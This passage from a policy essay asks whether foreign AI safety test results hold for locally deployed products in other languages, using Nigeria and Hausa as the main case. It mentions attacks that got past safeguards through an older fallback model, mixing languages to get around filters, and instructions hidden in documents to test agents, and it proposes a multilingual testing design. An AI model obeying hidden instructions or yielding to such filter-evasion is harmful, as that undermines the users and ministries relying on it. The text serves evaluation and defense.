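In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after the American export restrictions, users complained that it had got worse. An outside testing firm found that the model had not changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo describes this rerouting as quiet, which is only partly fair, since Anthropic had announced the basic arrangement in June. But a customer who had tested Fable 5 before the interruption might reasonably have expected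 the same performance afterwards.

Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 worked on the older fallback model. The product's resistance to attack therefore depended partly on that older model.

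A useful report would therefore give the model's exact version, the date and the safeguard settings, along with the service the testers used to reach the model, any instructions or tools they added, and the number of replies that came from a fallback model. Medicines regulators ask for similar detail before they rely on each other's work.

### Whether tests of the model are enough

The Ada Lovelace Institute researchers who warned about small changes to a product also argued that tests of a general-purpose model reveal little about whether a particular product is safe, because safety depends on who uses the product and for what. The perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* support this argument, because they came from a part of the product that a customer might not get.

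Defenders of model testing reply that training largely determines which dangerous capabilities a model has. A model that cannot plan an attack on a network will not gain that ability from a new chat interface. Criminals also choose their own tools, so the filters on the ministry's assistant will not stop them.

The reply is right about attackers, and a government can act on a warning from AISI without testing the model again. But the reply does not help a ministry decide whether to buy the assistant. The Ada Lovelace researchers have the better argument there, because a model with extensive medical knowledge can still misread a question in Hausa or follow a bad instruction from the company that built the product.

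### Which claims need a local check

| Claim in a foreign report | Is the foreign result enough? | Local check |
|---|---|---|
| The model can break into a certain kind of network | Yes, as a warning | Find out which of the country's systems lack updates or monitoring |
| The model can help someone make a biological weapon | Mostly | Find out how easily people can get the materials |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Only for the same language, version and settings | Have native speakers try to break the finished product, including with mixed languages |
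| An agent resists hidden instructions | Enough to reject a product that fails, not to approve one that passes | Hide instructions in local documents, with the real tools connected |
| The model gives correct medical advice | No | Have clinicians mark answers to patients' real questions |
| An automated grader is reliable | No | Compare it with native speakers on a sample of replies |

The third check should include the way people actually write. Many Nigerians mix English with Hausa, Yoruba or Pidgin in one message, and the Frontier Model Forum lists mixing languages as a known way to get around filters. The Canadian team in the Network's exercise had a similar worry about Farsi. It had translated the prompts into formal Farsi, but people often chat in an informal variety that is quite different.

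### A test that could settle the matter

Researchers could test whether results hold across languages and products by giving the same model one set of requests in several of each. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) did this for languages but not for products. It compared English requests with direct translations and with versions adapted to the local culture, and gave results for 59 languages. English results did not predict results in the other languages. The adapted requests drew fewer harmful answers than direct translations did from most of the leading models, but more from two others, including the open-weight Apertus-8B. A direct translation can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

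That study used an automated grader throughout and did not compare finished products. A fuller test could use 300 requests, some harmful and some harmless, each in English, in a direct Hausa translation and in a version rewritten by a Hausa speaker. Testers would send each version to an open-weight model with and without filters, and to two finished products built on it, producing 3,600 replies. If two people each spent five minutes on every reply, marking would take 600 hours in total, and several governments could share the work.

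If the model on its own did badly in Hausa, a buyer would need a different model or one with more training in the language. If it did well without the filters but badly with them, the filters would be at fault, and they are easier to replace than the model. The comparison between the two products matters most to a ministry that relies on foreign reports. If the safer product in English were also safer in Hausa, and the same held in other languages, the ministry could choose a product from a foreign ranking and test only that one. If the order changed, it would have to test every product on its shortlist.
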